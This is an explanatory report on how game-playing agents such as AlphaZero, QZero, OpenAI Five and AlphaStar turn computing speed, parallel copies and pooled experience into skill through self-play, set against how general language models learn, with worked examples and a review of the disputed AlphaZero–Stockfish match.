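# Digital advantages in game-playing agents and in general language models

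## What advantages does a digital learner have over a human one?

Digital advantages are the benefits a learning program gets from being software. A computer can run the program faster than a brain works, run it on as many machines as its owner can pay for, and copy what the program has learned without error. The program does not need a cleverer way of learning than a person has to get these benefits. The standard examples are game agents, which learn to play one game or a small set of games by trial and error. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, and OpenAI Five learned the team video game Dota 2. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, handle a far wider range of work, but people who write about them usually say they do not learn by trial and error.

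### How a game agent learns

In one simple form of Nim, two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last stick wins. A player who leaves the opponent a multiple of four every time is sure to win. A programmer could write that rule in a line of code, and the program would play perfectly without having learned anything. Much of the history of computer chess is similar. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts that Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined a search through possible moves with a function that scored each position. Its strength came far more from speed and built-in chess knowledge than from learning.

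A game agent starts without the rule. It chooses moves using a neural network, a mathematical function made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. For Nim, a tiny network would be enough. Its input would be the number of sticks left, and its output would be three probabilities, one for each move. The network is the agent's policy, which means it determines what the agent does next from what the agent observes. The weights start as random numbers, so the agent's first moves are not much better than random.

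The network plays inside an environment, which for Nim is a few lines of code that count the sticks, refuse illegal moves and declare the winner. The record of one complete game is a rollout. At the end the environment gives an outcome reward, say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a training algorithm changes the weights. In the plainest version of the method the change is

Δw = α · R · Σ ∇ log π(move | sticks left)

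where w stands for all the weights together, π for the policy, R for the reward and α for a small number that sets the size of the step. The sum runs over the moves that the program made in the game. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which to push the weights so that a move becomes more probable. After a win the weights go that way, and after a loss they go the opposite way. This is reinforcement learning: a system tries actions, and training adjusts it toward those that earn reward.

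Suppose the program opens by taking three sticks, which leaves seven. The opponent takes three, the program takes one of the remaining four, and the opponent takes the last three and wins. The formula now lowers the probability of both of the program's moves, although only the opening was a mistake, since with four sticks left every move loses against good play. The program can't learn from one game which move was the mistake, but it can over many games, because taking two from ten wins more often against a competent opponent than taking three. This kind of trial and error therefore needs a lot of practice, and the digital advantages are largely ways of supplying it.

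A human opponent would tire of Nim long before the program had played enough games to learn it. In self-play, the network plays against itself or an earlier version of itself, so nobody has to collect records of human games. Its opponent improves as it does, and the positions it learns from reflect its current level of play. Plaat describes these methods as ones that teach themselves which examples to learn from.

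### How developers build a general language model

A general language model is also a neural network, with vastly more weights, but its training begins without anything like a game. Developers run a very large body of text through the network and adjust the weights so that, at each point, it gives a higher probability to the word or piece of a word that in fact came next. People wrote most of that text, about nearly everything that people do, and the model's breadth comes from there. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the same point: human writing contains examples of an enormous variety of tasks, and a network trained on it picks up some competence at many of them. (David Silver led the AlphaZero work at DeepMind. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.)

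Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. In one form, people compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model toward the kind people prefer. In another, a program checks whether the final answer to a math problem is right or whether code passes its tests, and the result determines the reward. The terms used for Nim also apply here. The model is the policy, a codebase with its tests is an environment, and one attempt from start to finish is a rollout.

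Once the developer releases the model, its weights stop changing. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling the model it did a good job has no effect on its weights, and that a chatbot that seems to remember someone is drawing on notes in a separate database. The model can still adapt within a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) reports that when he wrote essays with a language model, its suggestions were bad for several paragraphs and became good once he had shown it his own rewriting. By the end of the session, the improvement was gone. Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning broadly enough to include this kind of adaptation, but lasting learning usually means a change in the weights.

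### Five advantages

Writers were listing the advantages of digital minds over human ones before today's language models existed. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorted them into better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation between copies, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Sotala and Bostrom were both writing about minds that did not yet exist, and Sotala called it an open question how far anyone could realise the advantages. A lecture abstract by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and a report from Google DeepMind later applied the same ideas to working systems. Five of the advantages directly affect learning.

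**Acting faster than a human.** Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, a gap of seven orders of magnitude according to Bostrom's list at AI Impacts. This comparison of components overstates the gap between minds, because a large network needs an enormous number of operations for each output. Sotala uses a more useful measure, which is how much thinking a mind can do in a given time. By that measure, a mind that is only 10% faster gains more than an extra month of thinking every year.

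Extra hardware does not always make a learner faster, however. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, by which n processors speed up a program by a factor of 1/((1−f) + f/n), where f is the fraction of the work that they can share. If they can share 90% of it, a thousand processors make the program only about ten times faster. Learning speed also depends on how quickly the environment responds. A simulated game of Nim responds in microseconds, but a customer or a chemical reaction takes longer.

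A digital learner can run many copies of itself at once. A thousand processors may not play one game of Nim much faster, but they can play a thousand games at the same time. Sotala contrasts this with human workers, who take two or three decades to become productive and, by an American estimate he cites, cost more than 200,000 dollars each to raise to the age of 18. A copy of a program costs only the hardware it runs on, so hardware limits how many copies there can be. Copying alone does not produce learning, since a thousand programs that each play a game and discard the record are no better at Nim afterwards.

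**Pooling the copies' experience.** What turns the thousand games into learning is a shared set of weights. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, describes thousands of identical programs that each look at different data and then average their weight changes. In the Nim example every copy starts from the same weights, plays one game and works out its own Δw, and all of them then adopt

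Δw = (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_N) / N

The result is exactly the change that one machine would have computed after playing all N games in a row with those weights and averaging over them, but the whole batch takes about as long as one game. This saves time, though the program still needs just as many games. "Parallel experience" means using the experience of many copies to update one set of weights in this way.

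People cannot copy what they have learned directly into one another. One player can tell another what happened, but the listener must rebuild the lesson from words. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that synchronise periodically, so that each has whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. He added that direct transfer needs a common format. Similarly, averaging weights makes sense only between copies whose weights mean the same thing. Sharing recordings is less restrictive because any system can train on another's logs, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, warn that watching someone else's decisions can be insufficient for learning to make them. A log of moves may not show what the player knew when choosing them.

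The narrow human channel may also be useful. Genewein and colleagues relay Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, compact abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information, and that machines with wide channels may never need to. They reply that models trained on human text do seem to reason with human abstractions, but leave open whether that is enough.

Once training is over, anyone with the file of weights can run an exact copy of the player, with the same skill, on another machine. Hinton contrasts this with a hypothetical analog computer whose learning depends on the peculiarities of its own hardware. When that hardware fails, its knowledge is lost unless another machine has learned to imitate its outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process". Digital hardware avoids this problem, but it uses more energy and must be manufactured more precisely.

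An exact copy reproduces a whole network, whereas Sotala also envisioned one mind giving another a self-contained skill module, provided that skills can be separated into modules. In a neural network they mostly cannot, because the same weights serve many purposes. Nobody can extract AlphaZero's chess skill and add it to a language model. The closest thing in common use is the adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model, but it fits only that model.

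**Learning without pause.** People get bored and tired. Sotala notes that a program need not have boredom built in, and Bostrom notes that a processor does not tire after a few hours of work or decay after a few decades. These traits help a system work without pause, but they are not enough for it to learn without pause. A released language model can answer questions day and night for a year without its weights changing. To keep learning, a system also needs a steady supply of experience, a signal of success or failure, and a procedure that keeps updating the weights without damaging what the system has already learned. Silver and Sutton call for agents that learn this way, from one continuous stream of experience over a lifetime.

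### The argument in three steps

Put together, these ideas yield an argument that appears in several versions:

1. Game agents have these advantages, and owe their superhuman play to them.
2. General language models lack some of them.
3. The open question is therefore whether one system can have all of them and be general too.

According to Silver and Sutton, reinforcement learning mastered one simulated task after another but did not extend from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. The field then turned to human text and gained generality, but lost an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself. They expect the next generation of systems to combine that ability with generality. Patel sees a similar gap in office work. His language models do not improve with practice as his human editors do, and he thinks this is the main reason companies get so little humanlike labour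 from the models. If a model could learn on the job, its copies could merge what each had learned, so one system would in effect be learning every job in the economy.

For Silver and Sutton, the main problem is the source of the training data, which comes from people when it should come from the agent's own actions. Patel's main concern is timing, since the model stops learning when it goes into use. A model could overcome the first limit but not the second by training on millions of its own attempts at programming problems and then going into use with frozen weights.

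Hinton's abstract gives another reason to doubt the second step. His examples of copies that pool their learning are GPT-4 and Gemini, not game agents, and he says pooling is why they can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Language models also act quickly, run in many copies and can be copied exactly. If they lack anything on the list of five, it must be something narrower than the usual description suggests, perhaps pooled experience of their own actions or learning that continues after release.

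Each of the three steps needs a test. Whether game agents had all five advantages depends on how they trained and whether any of them kept learning once in use. The claim about language models needs checking against current practice, because both essays date from the first half of 2025. The two essays disagree about whether the combination is possible. Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology is a sufficient foundation, given the right algorithms. Patel sees no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models, though he expects that someone will eventually find one.

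## How does self-play turn computing power into skill?

AlphaZero began with random weights and learned chess in nine hours by playing only against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described the method and reported a match against Stockfish, which had won the main computer chess championship the year before. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) gave a fuller account and reported a new match. Most of the method came from AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that played only Go, which was presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017). Self-play is much older. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained TD-Gammon, a network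 that Plaat names as a landmark, to play backgammon by playing against itself.

### One cycle of training

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is p, a policy that lists a probability for each possible move, as in the Nim example. The other is v, a forecast of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Both outputs are useless when the network's weights are random.

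The Nim program chose its moves straight from its probabilities. AlphaZero looks ahead first, with a method known as Monte Carlo tree search. During training it runs 800 simulations before every move. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows one line of play, choosing moves for both sides, until it reaches a position that the search has not looked at before. At each step it takes the move with the highest value of

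Q + k · P · √N_all / (1 + N)

where N is the number of earlier simulations that tried this move, N_all is the number that tried any move from the same position, and P is the network's probability for the move. Q is the average forecast for the positions that those simulations reached, and k is a constant. The part after the plus sign is a bonus that favours moves with a high P and shrinks as a move collects visits. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates highly and shifts toward moves that have turned out well. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search adds that forecast to the averages of all the moves along the line. If the line ends in checkmate or a draw, the search uses the exact result instead.

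After 800 simulations, the search converts the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, π. A move that received half the visits gets a probability of one half. (In the Nim formula π stood for the policy. Here the policy is p, and π is the output of the search.) AlphaZero draws its move at random according to π, then searches again for the other side, and continues until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position from the game becomes a training example, stored with its π and with z from the point of view of the player to move. Training then changes the weights, θ, to reduce the loss

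l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared gap between the result, z, and the forecast, v. A single result is weak evidence about a position, since a player can spoil a winning position with a later mistake. Over millions of games, however, the forecast that makes this term smallest is the average result.

The expression πᵀ log p is the sum, over all moves, of the search's probability for a move times the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move. Its negative, −πᵀ log p, is smallest when p equals π, so reducing it trains the network to output the search's probabilities directly.

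The last term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a small constant, c (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It keeps the weights from growing large, which makes the network less likely to fit chance details of particular games.

Each training step uses 4,096 positions, and the updated network plays the next games. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version had to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the best earlier version before it could generate training data. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with the latest weights.

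### One position with invented numbers

Suppose that a position offers three moves worth considering. Move A captures a pawn, B castles, and C sacrifices a knight. The network gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and its forecast for the position is v = 0.10, a slight advantage. Let k be 1. After 100 simulations, the search has found that the sacrifice leads to positions with an average forecast of 0.30, much better than the positions after A or B. If those averages stay the same for the rest of the search, the visits come out like this:

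| Move | p | Visits after 100 | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus | Visits after 800 | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, capture | 0.60 | 70 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 70 | 0.0875 |
| B, castle | 0.30 | 20 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 30 | 0.0375 |
| C, sacrifice | 0.10 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 700 | 0.875 |

Simulation 101 explores the sacrifice, as do nearly all the simulations after it. Castling gets ten more visits because its bonus grows slowly while the search explores other moves.

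Suppose the player goes on to win, so z = 1. The forecast term of the loss is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. The move term is −(0.0875 · ln 0.60 + 0.0375 · ln 0.30 + 0.875 · ln 0.10), about 2.10, and nearly all of it comes from the low probability the network gave the sacrifice. If p matched π exactly, the term would fall to about 0.45. Training changes each move's score in proportion to π − p, which is +0.775 for the sacrifice, −0.51 for the capture and −0.26 for castling. The step is small because this position is one of 4,096 in its batch. But if similar positions keep giving similar search results, the network will learn to give the sacrifice a high probability before any search.

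If the player had made the sacrifice and lost, z would be −1. Training would then lower the forecast v but still raise the probability of the sacrifice, whereas the plain method from the Nim example would lower that probability. AlphaZero's search provides a separate target for every move, regardless of who wins.

### Why the search can teach the network

A network can learn from a search that relies on its own forecasts because the search uses more information than a single forecast. The network evaluates the current position once, whereas the search combines evaluations of hundreds of positions further ahead, where the consequences of a move are often easier to see. For example, a network may undervalue a sacrifice but correctly evaluate the winning position three moves later. Silver and colleagues argue that errors in individual forecasts tend to cancel when the search averages over many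 of them. Near the end of a game, some simulations also reach positions where the rules settle the result, so no forecast is needed.

Training then teaches the network to approximate in one evaluation what the search found with 800. The next search starts from better probabilities and forecasts, so its 800 simulations find stronger moves, which become the new training targets. DeepMind (2017) describes the same loop in a post on AlphaGo Zero, where each round improves the system a little and raises the quality of the games it learns from.

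Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger than its network alone. Chess and Go players measure strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Silver and colleagues rated the full program at 5,185 after 40 days of training and 29 million games. The network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. The full program had five seconds per move in that test, against about 0.4 seconds in training, so the gap overstates what the network could gain from any one training search. Even so, the search was far stronger than the network after all that training, and the network could still learn from it.

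The search does not always improve on the network. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (2022) points out that AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy if the search never visits some of the available moves, and proposes a variant that does much better with few simulations. AlphaZero itself adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that a move the network rates very low may still be tried. The result z provides another check. If the network and the search both overrate some kind of position, the program will keep steering into it and losing, and its forecasts for such positions will fall.

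To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human Go players. This network predicted human moves better than the self-play network did, and it was the stronger player in the early hours of training, but within 24 hours the self-play program was beating it. The targets in self-play improve along with the player, whereas a network trained to imitate people has targets only as good as those people's moves.

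### Forty-four million games in nine hours

Nearly all of AlphaZero's training hardware was used to play games. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (chips that Google designed for neural networks) to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to update the weights. In chess, each move took about 40 milliseconds, and the system played 44 million games in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need some 12,000 years to play as many. Each chip finished a game roughly every 3.7 seconds, so a single chip would have needed about five years.

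The playing copies pooled their experience by sending records of their games to the training chips and receiving new weights in return, rather than by averaging weight changes as Hinton describes.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish in chess after four hours of training, at step 300,000 of 700,000. By then it had played roughly 19 million games, if it played them at a steady rate. In shogi, it passed the champion program Elmo in under two hours. In Go, it took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The *Science* version of the paper gives the same times for chess, but it lists 16 training chips instead of 64, and 30 hours instead of eight to pass that version of AlphaGo.

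Self-play training left AlphaZero with less to compute during a game, because it had already done much of its computing and stored the result in its weights. In the 2017 match, it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, which relied on fast search with an evaluation that people had designed and tuned.

### The dispute over the Stockfish match

In the 2017 match, AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 with white and three with black, and drew the other 72. *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the Chess.com report, described the match as closed-door. Programmers of chess engines soon objected to the conditions.

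Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that Pineta copied to the Lichess forum as *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Each program had one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had worked hard to make it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, and the fixed minute made that work useless. Another critic noted in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) that most competitions instead give each player a total time for the whole game. Romstad added that DeepMind had used a year-old version of Stockfish, running on more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested.

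Another complaint was that DeepMind gave Stockfish only one gigabyte of memory for the table where it stores positions it has already analysed. A contributor to *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, calculated that at 70 million positions a second Stockfish would overwrite the whole table about once a second. But an open letter to DeepMind on Stockfish's forum, which Chess for All Ages (2018) quotes, said AlphaZero had won "very impressively".

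The *Science* version addressed most of these points. AlphaZero and Stockfish played 1,000 games, with three hours per side and 15 extra seconds for each move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship, and chess24 noted at the time that the rest of its configuration matched too. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. It also won matches against the newest development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening library, and it beat the standard version even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

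If a draw counts as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57% in the second, equivalent to leads of about 100 and 50 Elo points. The two matches differed in too many ways to attribute the whole drop to Stockfish's better settings, but the drop suggests that the critics were right to question the margin. They had less reason to question the winner, since AlphaZero also won the second match. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and cannot use TPUs, so there is no neutral way to give both programs equal computing power.

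The size of AlphaZero's win over Stockfish matters little to the question of how it learned. Chess programs had been beating the best humans for two decades, so a program that only drew with Stockfish would still have gone from random moves to superhuman play in a few hours. Repeated training runs at DeepMind reached similar strength, and other groups later rebuilt the method in projects such as ELF OpenGo and KataGo, so the evidence doesn't rest on one run by one company.

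### What people supplied

Silver and colleagues say AlphaZero learned chess with no knowledge beyond the rules, but they report that this included a perfect simulator of the game. The program used the rules to referee the games it played and, during its search, to work out what position each move would lead to, when a line of play was over and who had won. AlphaZero never had to learn that bishops move diagonally, because it sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

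People also chose how to encode positions and moves for the network. For chess, the input is 119 grids of eight squares by eight. Most record where each kind of piece stood over the last eight positions, and others hold facts that the board alone does not show, such as which side may still castle. The output covers 4,672 possible moves. The details of this encoding seem not to have mattered much, since a plain list of moves gave almost the same final strength with slightly slower training. DeepMind also adjusted the random noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game and counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws.

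DeepMind built AlphaZero without piece values, measures of king safety, opening libraries or tables of solved endgames, which make up nearly all of a conventional chess program. DeepMind used the same algorithm and network design for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. People therefore contributed mainly exact rules and an undisputed score, and few tasks outside games have both.

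### Go without search

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to determine which moves are legal and who has won, and also to look ahead. QZero, a more recent Go program, uses them only to determine legal moves and the winner. Liu and Wang (2026) trained it at the Chinese company NetEase and described it in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*. QZero starts from random weights and learns from self-play, without human games or search during training.

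QZero's network has one output for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. Each output, Q, is a forecast of the final result if the player makes that move, and QZero is more likely to play moves with higher forecasts. There is no search to supply π, so the training target comes from the next position in the same game. The opponent moves there, and a good result for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved, so the target is the opponent's expected result with the sign reversed, plus a small adjustment that favours varied play. For the last move of the game, the target is the actual result, with a bonus for the size of the win.

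A network trained by self-play learns the end of the game first, then earlier positions. In Nim, it would first learn that a player facing one, two or three sticks can win at once. Every move from four sticks leaves the opponent one, two or three, so the training targets for those moves become losses. The network then learns that leaving the opponent four sticks wins, and eventually it learns the same about eight.

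Self-play is vulnerable at the start, when a random network produces its own training targets. In three attempts at ordinary training, the outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered. Liu and Wang then added an initial training phase in which the final result of each game served as the target for all its moves, and all three attempts with this phase succeeded. After that phase, the program drew its training examples at random from a store of up to 300 million recorded moves, a limit they later cut to 150 million.

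QZero trained for five months on seven graphics cards, one for playing and six for training. The finished network reached the rank of 5 dan against people on an online Go platform, an estimated 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. Its developers call this comparable to AlphaGo, but they are comparing it with the original AlphaGo's network playing without search, which was rated about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's network alone reached 3,055, and top professionals are at about 3,600 to 3,800. Ratings from different groups of players are only roughly comparable, but QZero is clearly well short of superhuman.

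QZero shows that a program can learn to play Go well through self-play without any search in training. Whether it could become superhuman that way is uncertain, because its hardware was so different from AlphaZero's. QZero trained for five months on seven cards, or about 25,000 card-hours, while AlphaZero's Go training in the 2017 account used 170,000 chip-hours just to play the games, on a different kind of chip. QZero was also still improving steadily when Liu and Wang tested it. They leave open whether learning or search makes better use of a given amount of computing power, and invite anyone with enough hardware to test this.

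## Did game agents learn faster than humans, or only practise more?

AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours, but it needed 44 million games. Whether it learned faster than a person depends on what "faster" means. An agent may choose each action more quickly than a person, gain more skill per hour, or gain more skill from the same number of games. Only the last would make it a better learner rather than just one that practises more.

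OpenAI Five is a good case for distinguishing faster learning from more practice, because its developers measured its reaction time and ran experiments on what sped up its training. It played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight across a map until one destroys the main building in the other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and sees only the parts of the map near the team's own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) puts a typical game at 45 minutes and about 20,000 decisions, each among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. By comparison, a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves, with about 35 legal choices at each. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts handled some decisions,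 such as the order in which heroes bought items.

### The speed of one decision

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, so a program could in principle act every 33 milliseconds. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame. Its network received frames in bundles of four, and the game ran for another four frames while the network computed a response. It therefore responded to an event five to eight frames later, depending on where the event fell in the bundle, a delay of 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. People typically react to something they see in about 250 milliseconds. Berner and colleagues took that figure from a study of medical students because reliable data on Dota professionals were hard to find, and they suspect that people react more slowly in a real game.

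A lead of 33 milliseconds is tiny next to the ten-million-fold speed gap between neurons and processors on Bostrom's list. The developers chose to give up most of that gap, partly to bring the agent closer to human reactions and partly because acting less often reduced the computation needed for training. A less obvious advantage was that OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values at every step, covering everything its team could see, whereas a person has to click around the map to find the same information.

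Decision speed contributed even less to OpenAI Five's learning. During training, the developers ran the games at about half normal speed because the same machines could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once. Each copy of the agent therefore gathered experience at about half the rate of a human player. AlphaZero, by contrast, chose its training moves far faster than a person could.

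DeepMind's AlphaStar allows a more direct test of how much fast action matters. It learned StarCraft II, in which two players each build an economy and command an army of many units in real time, so speed matters more than in Dota. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report limiting it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar also needed about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act on it, and it decided in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to notice something unexpected. In a smaller experiment, a much lower action limit made the agent much weaker, but a higher limit also made it weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent allowed to act faster may spend its training refining its control of individual units instead of learning varied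 strategies.

An earlier version of AlphaStar, with looser limits and a view of the whole map, had beaten the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. In *AlphaStar* (2019), the post announcing the matches, DeepMind's team credited better decisions rather than faster clicking, noting that the agent averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later, the team clarified that TLO's rapid-fire hotkeys had inflated his count and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either man's, which weakens the comparison. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, AI Impacts expected similar trouble with future comparisons between people and machines.

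The final AlphaStar, with the stricter limits and a camera view like a human player's, still ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server, so playing at that level does not require superhuman speed. That level is lower than "superhuman" suggests, though, since AlphaStar's highest rating, 6,275 for one of the game's three races, was just below TLO's 6,336.

### How one network learned from many thousands of games at once

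OpenAI (2019) reported that OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months, an average of 250 years a day, which fits the 180 days on which training ran. If OpenAI counted each game once, collecting 250 years of play in a day would take about 180,000 simultaneous games running at half speed. Counting each of the five heroes separately would multiply the experience by five. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) multiplied an early version's 180 years a day in this way to get 900.

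Four kinds of machine connected these games to one set of weights:

1. Rollout machines ran the games on ordinary processors, with between 80,000 and 172,800 cores in use at different times. They did not run the network.
2. At every step, a rollout machine sent its observations to the forward-pass machines. These were 500 to 1,440 graphics processors (GPUs) that ran the network on about 60 requests at a time and sent back actions.
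3. After 256 steps, or 34 seconds of game time, the rollout machine sent its record to the optimizers, another 480 to 1,536 GPUs. Each optimizer picked 120 or so snippets of 16 steps at random and computed a weight change from them. The system averaged these changes and applied the result to the shared weights.
4. After 32 such updates, the optimizers published a new version of the weights to a central store called the controller, and the forward-pass machines fetched it.

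The latest version played itself in 80% of the games and an older version in the other 20%, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it no longer met. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, refines the formula from the Nim example. It replaces the final reward with the difference between how well things went after an action and how well the network had predicted they would go. It also removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than about 20% from its value when the agent took the action.

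The largest updates each used 1,536 × 120 × 16 = 2,949,120 timesteps. A timestep covers four frames, or 0.133 seconds, so the batch held about 392,000 seconds of game time, which is four and a half days. Five copies of the network each controlled a hero, so counting each hero's time separately gives about 23 days. Both figures assume that few snippets appear twice in a batch, which is reasonable because the developers aimed to use each piece of data about once.

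Each update used a batch of around two million timesteps, or three days of play, and took about two seconds. A new version of the weights appeared every 32 updates, or roughly once a minute, and drew on about a hundred days of new play. These figures are consistent with the 45,000 years of play that OpenAI reported. The run had passed version 220,000 by April 2019, which at one to three million timesteps per update gives between 29,000 and 94,000 years.

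Berner and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the cost went on playing, split evenly between the game processors and the forward-pass GPUs, and about 30% on the optimizers.

### What the extra games bought

Berner and colleagues ran smaller training runs of about a week each to find out how much a bigger batch helps. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which a random player scores 0 and a player 8.3 points ahead of an opponent wins about 80% of games. A scripted bot that could beat beginners scored about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. The baseline batch was 122,880 timesteps, or four and a half hours of game time. With a batch eight times larger, the agent needed about 2.5 times fewer updates to reach a rating of 175.

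The larger batch also needed eight times as many machines and eight times as much play per update. Reaching 175 therefore took 8 / 2.5 = 3.2 times as much experience in total. Training took less time, but the agent gained less skill per game. This is expected because averaging over more games reduces the random error in the estimated direction of improvement only with the square root of the number of games. Eight times the data makes the estimate about 2.8 times more precise, and the network still takes only one step per update.

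The larger batch may have needed less extra practice later in training, because the speedup grew with the rating and agents reach 175 early. The team also did not retune the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, for each batch size. After the match against OG, they trained a second agent, called Rerun, from random weights with the finished setup. Rerun used the larger batch and took about two months to train. The team estimates that the smaller batch would have taken at least five.

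The quality of the data mattered as well as the amount. A game could take up to two hours to run, and at first each rollout machine sent its record only when the game ended. By then the optimizers had made thousands of updates, and weight changes computed from the old games were often useless or harmful. The formula for these changes assumes that the current policy chose the recorded actions, but an earlier version had chosen them.

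The team called the number of model versions between generating data and using it *staleness*. To measure its effect, they made rollout machines hold their data in a queue before sending it. A staleness of about eight versions, only a few minutes in a run lasting months, slowed learning significantly. The final system therefore sent data about once a minute and aimed for a staleness between zero and one. A system that waited for perfectly fresh data learned about as much per update, but took nearly three times as long in real time to reach a rating of 150.

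Reusing data also slowed learning. The team cut the number of rollout machines to a half, a quarter and an eighth while keeping the optimizers the same, so the optimizers drew each snippet more often. Learning was about half as fast when each snippet was used two or three times. With an eighth of the machines, and about six uses per snippet, the agent seemed to stall at a rating below 75, well short of the scripted bot. Fewer machines also meant less varied games, so repetition may not account for the whole effect. Berner and colleagues nevertheless took the result as a sign of "how sample inefficient" their algorithms are. A chess student can keep learning from the same lost game, but OpenAI Five could make good use of a stretch of play only about once.

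This limit on reusing data comes from the training method, and other methods allow more reuse. AlphaStar used each record twice, correcting for data that an older policy had produced, and QZero drew its examples from a store of many millions of old moves.

### Why AlphaStar trained against a league

More games help an agent only if its opponents keep exposing its weaknesses. In StarCraft, an early attack may beat a player who invests in the economy, a strong defence may beat the early attack, and the investor may beat the defender. A network that trains only against its latest version can cycle through these strategies forever, beating its previous version each time without becoming harder to beat overall.

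Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents in a league. Three were main agents, one for each race, which they wanted to be strong. Three main exploiters trained mostly against the current main agents to find ways to beat them. Six league exploiters searched for strategies that no player in the league could counter. The system regularly saved frozen copies of all twelve as further opponents, and the league had almost 900 players by the end of its 44 days.

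A main agent played about a third of its games as ordinary self-play. For half of them, the system chose a past player with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's current chance of beating that player and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose p is 2 and there are three past players, whom the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent meets the weakest of them in about 1% of these games, the middle one in 28% and the strongest in 71%. It wastes almost no time on opponents it can already beat. The remaining 15% of its games were against strong past exploiters and old main agents that it had forgotten how to beat.

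Smaller experiments showed what each part contributed. Plain self-play produced an agent rated at 1,519 Elo, almost as high as the 1,540 of an agent that also played against past players chosen by this formula. But the self-play agent forgot much more. Its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone, so the main agents had mostly stopped cycling between strategies.

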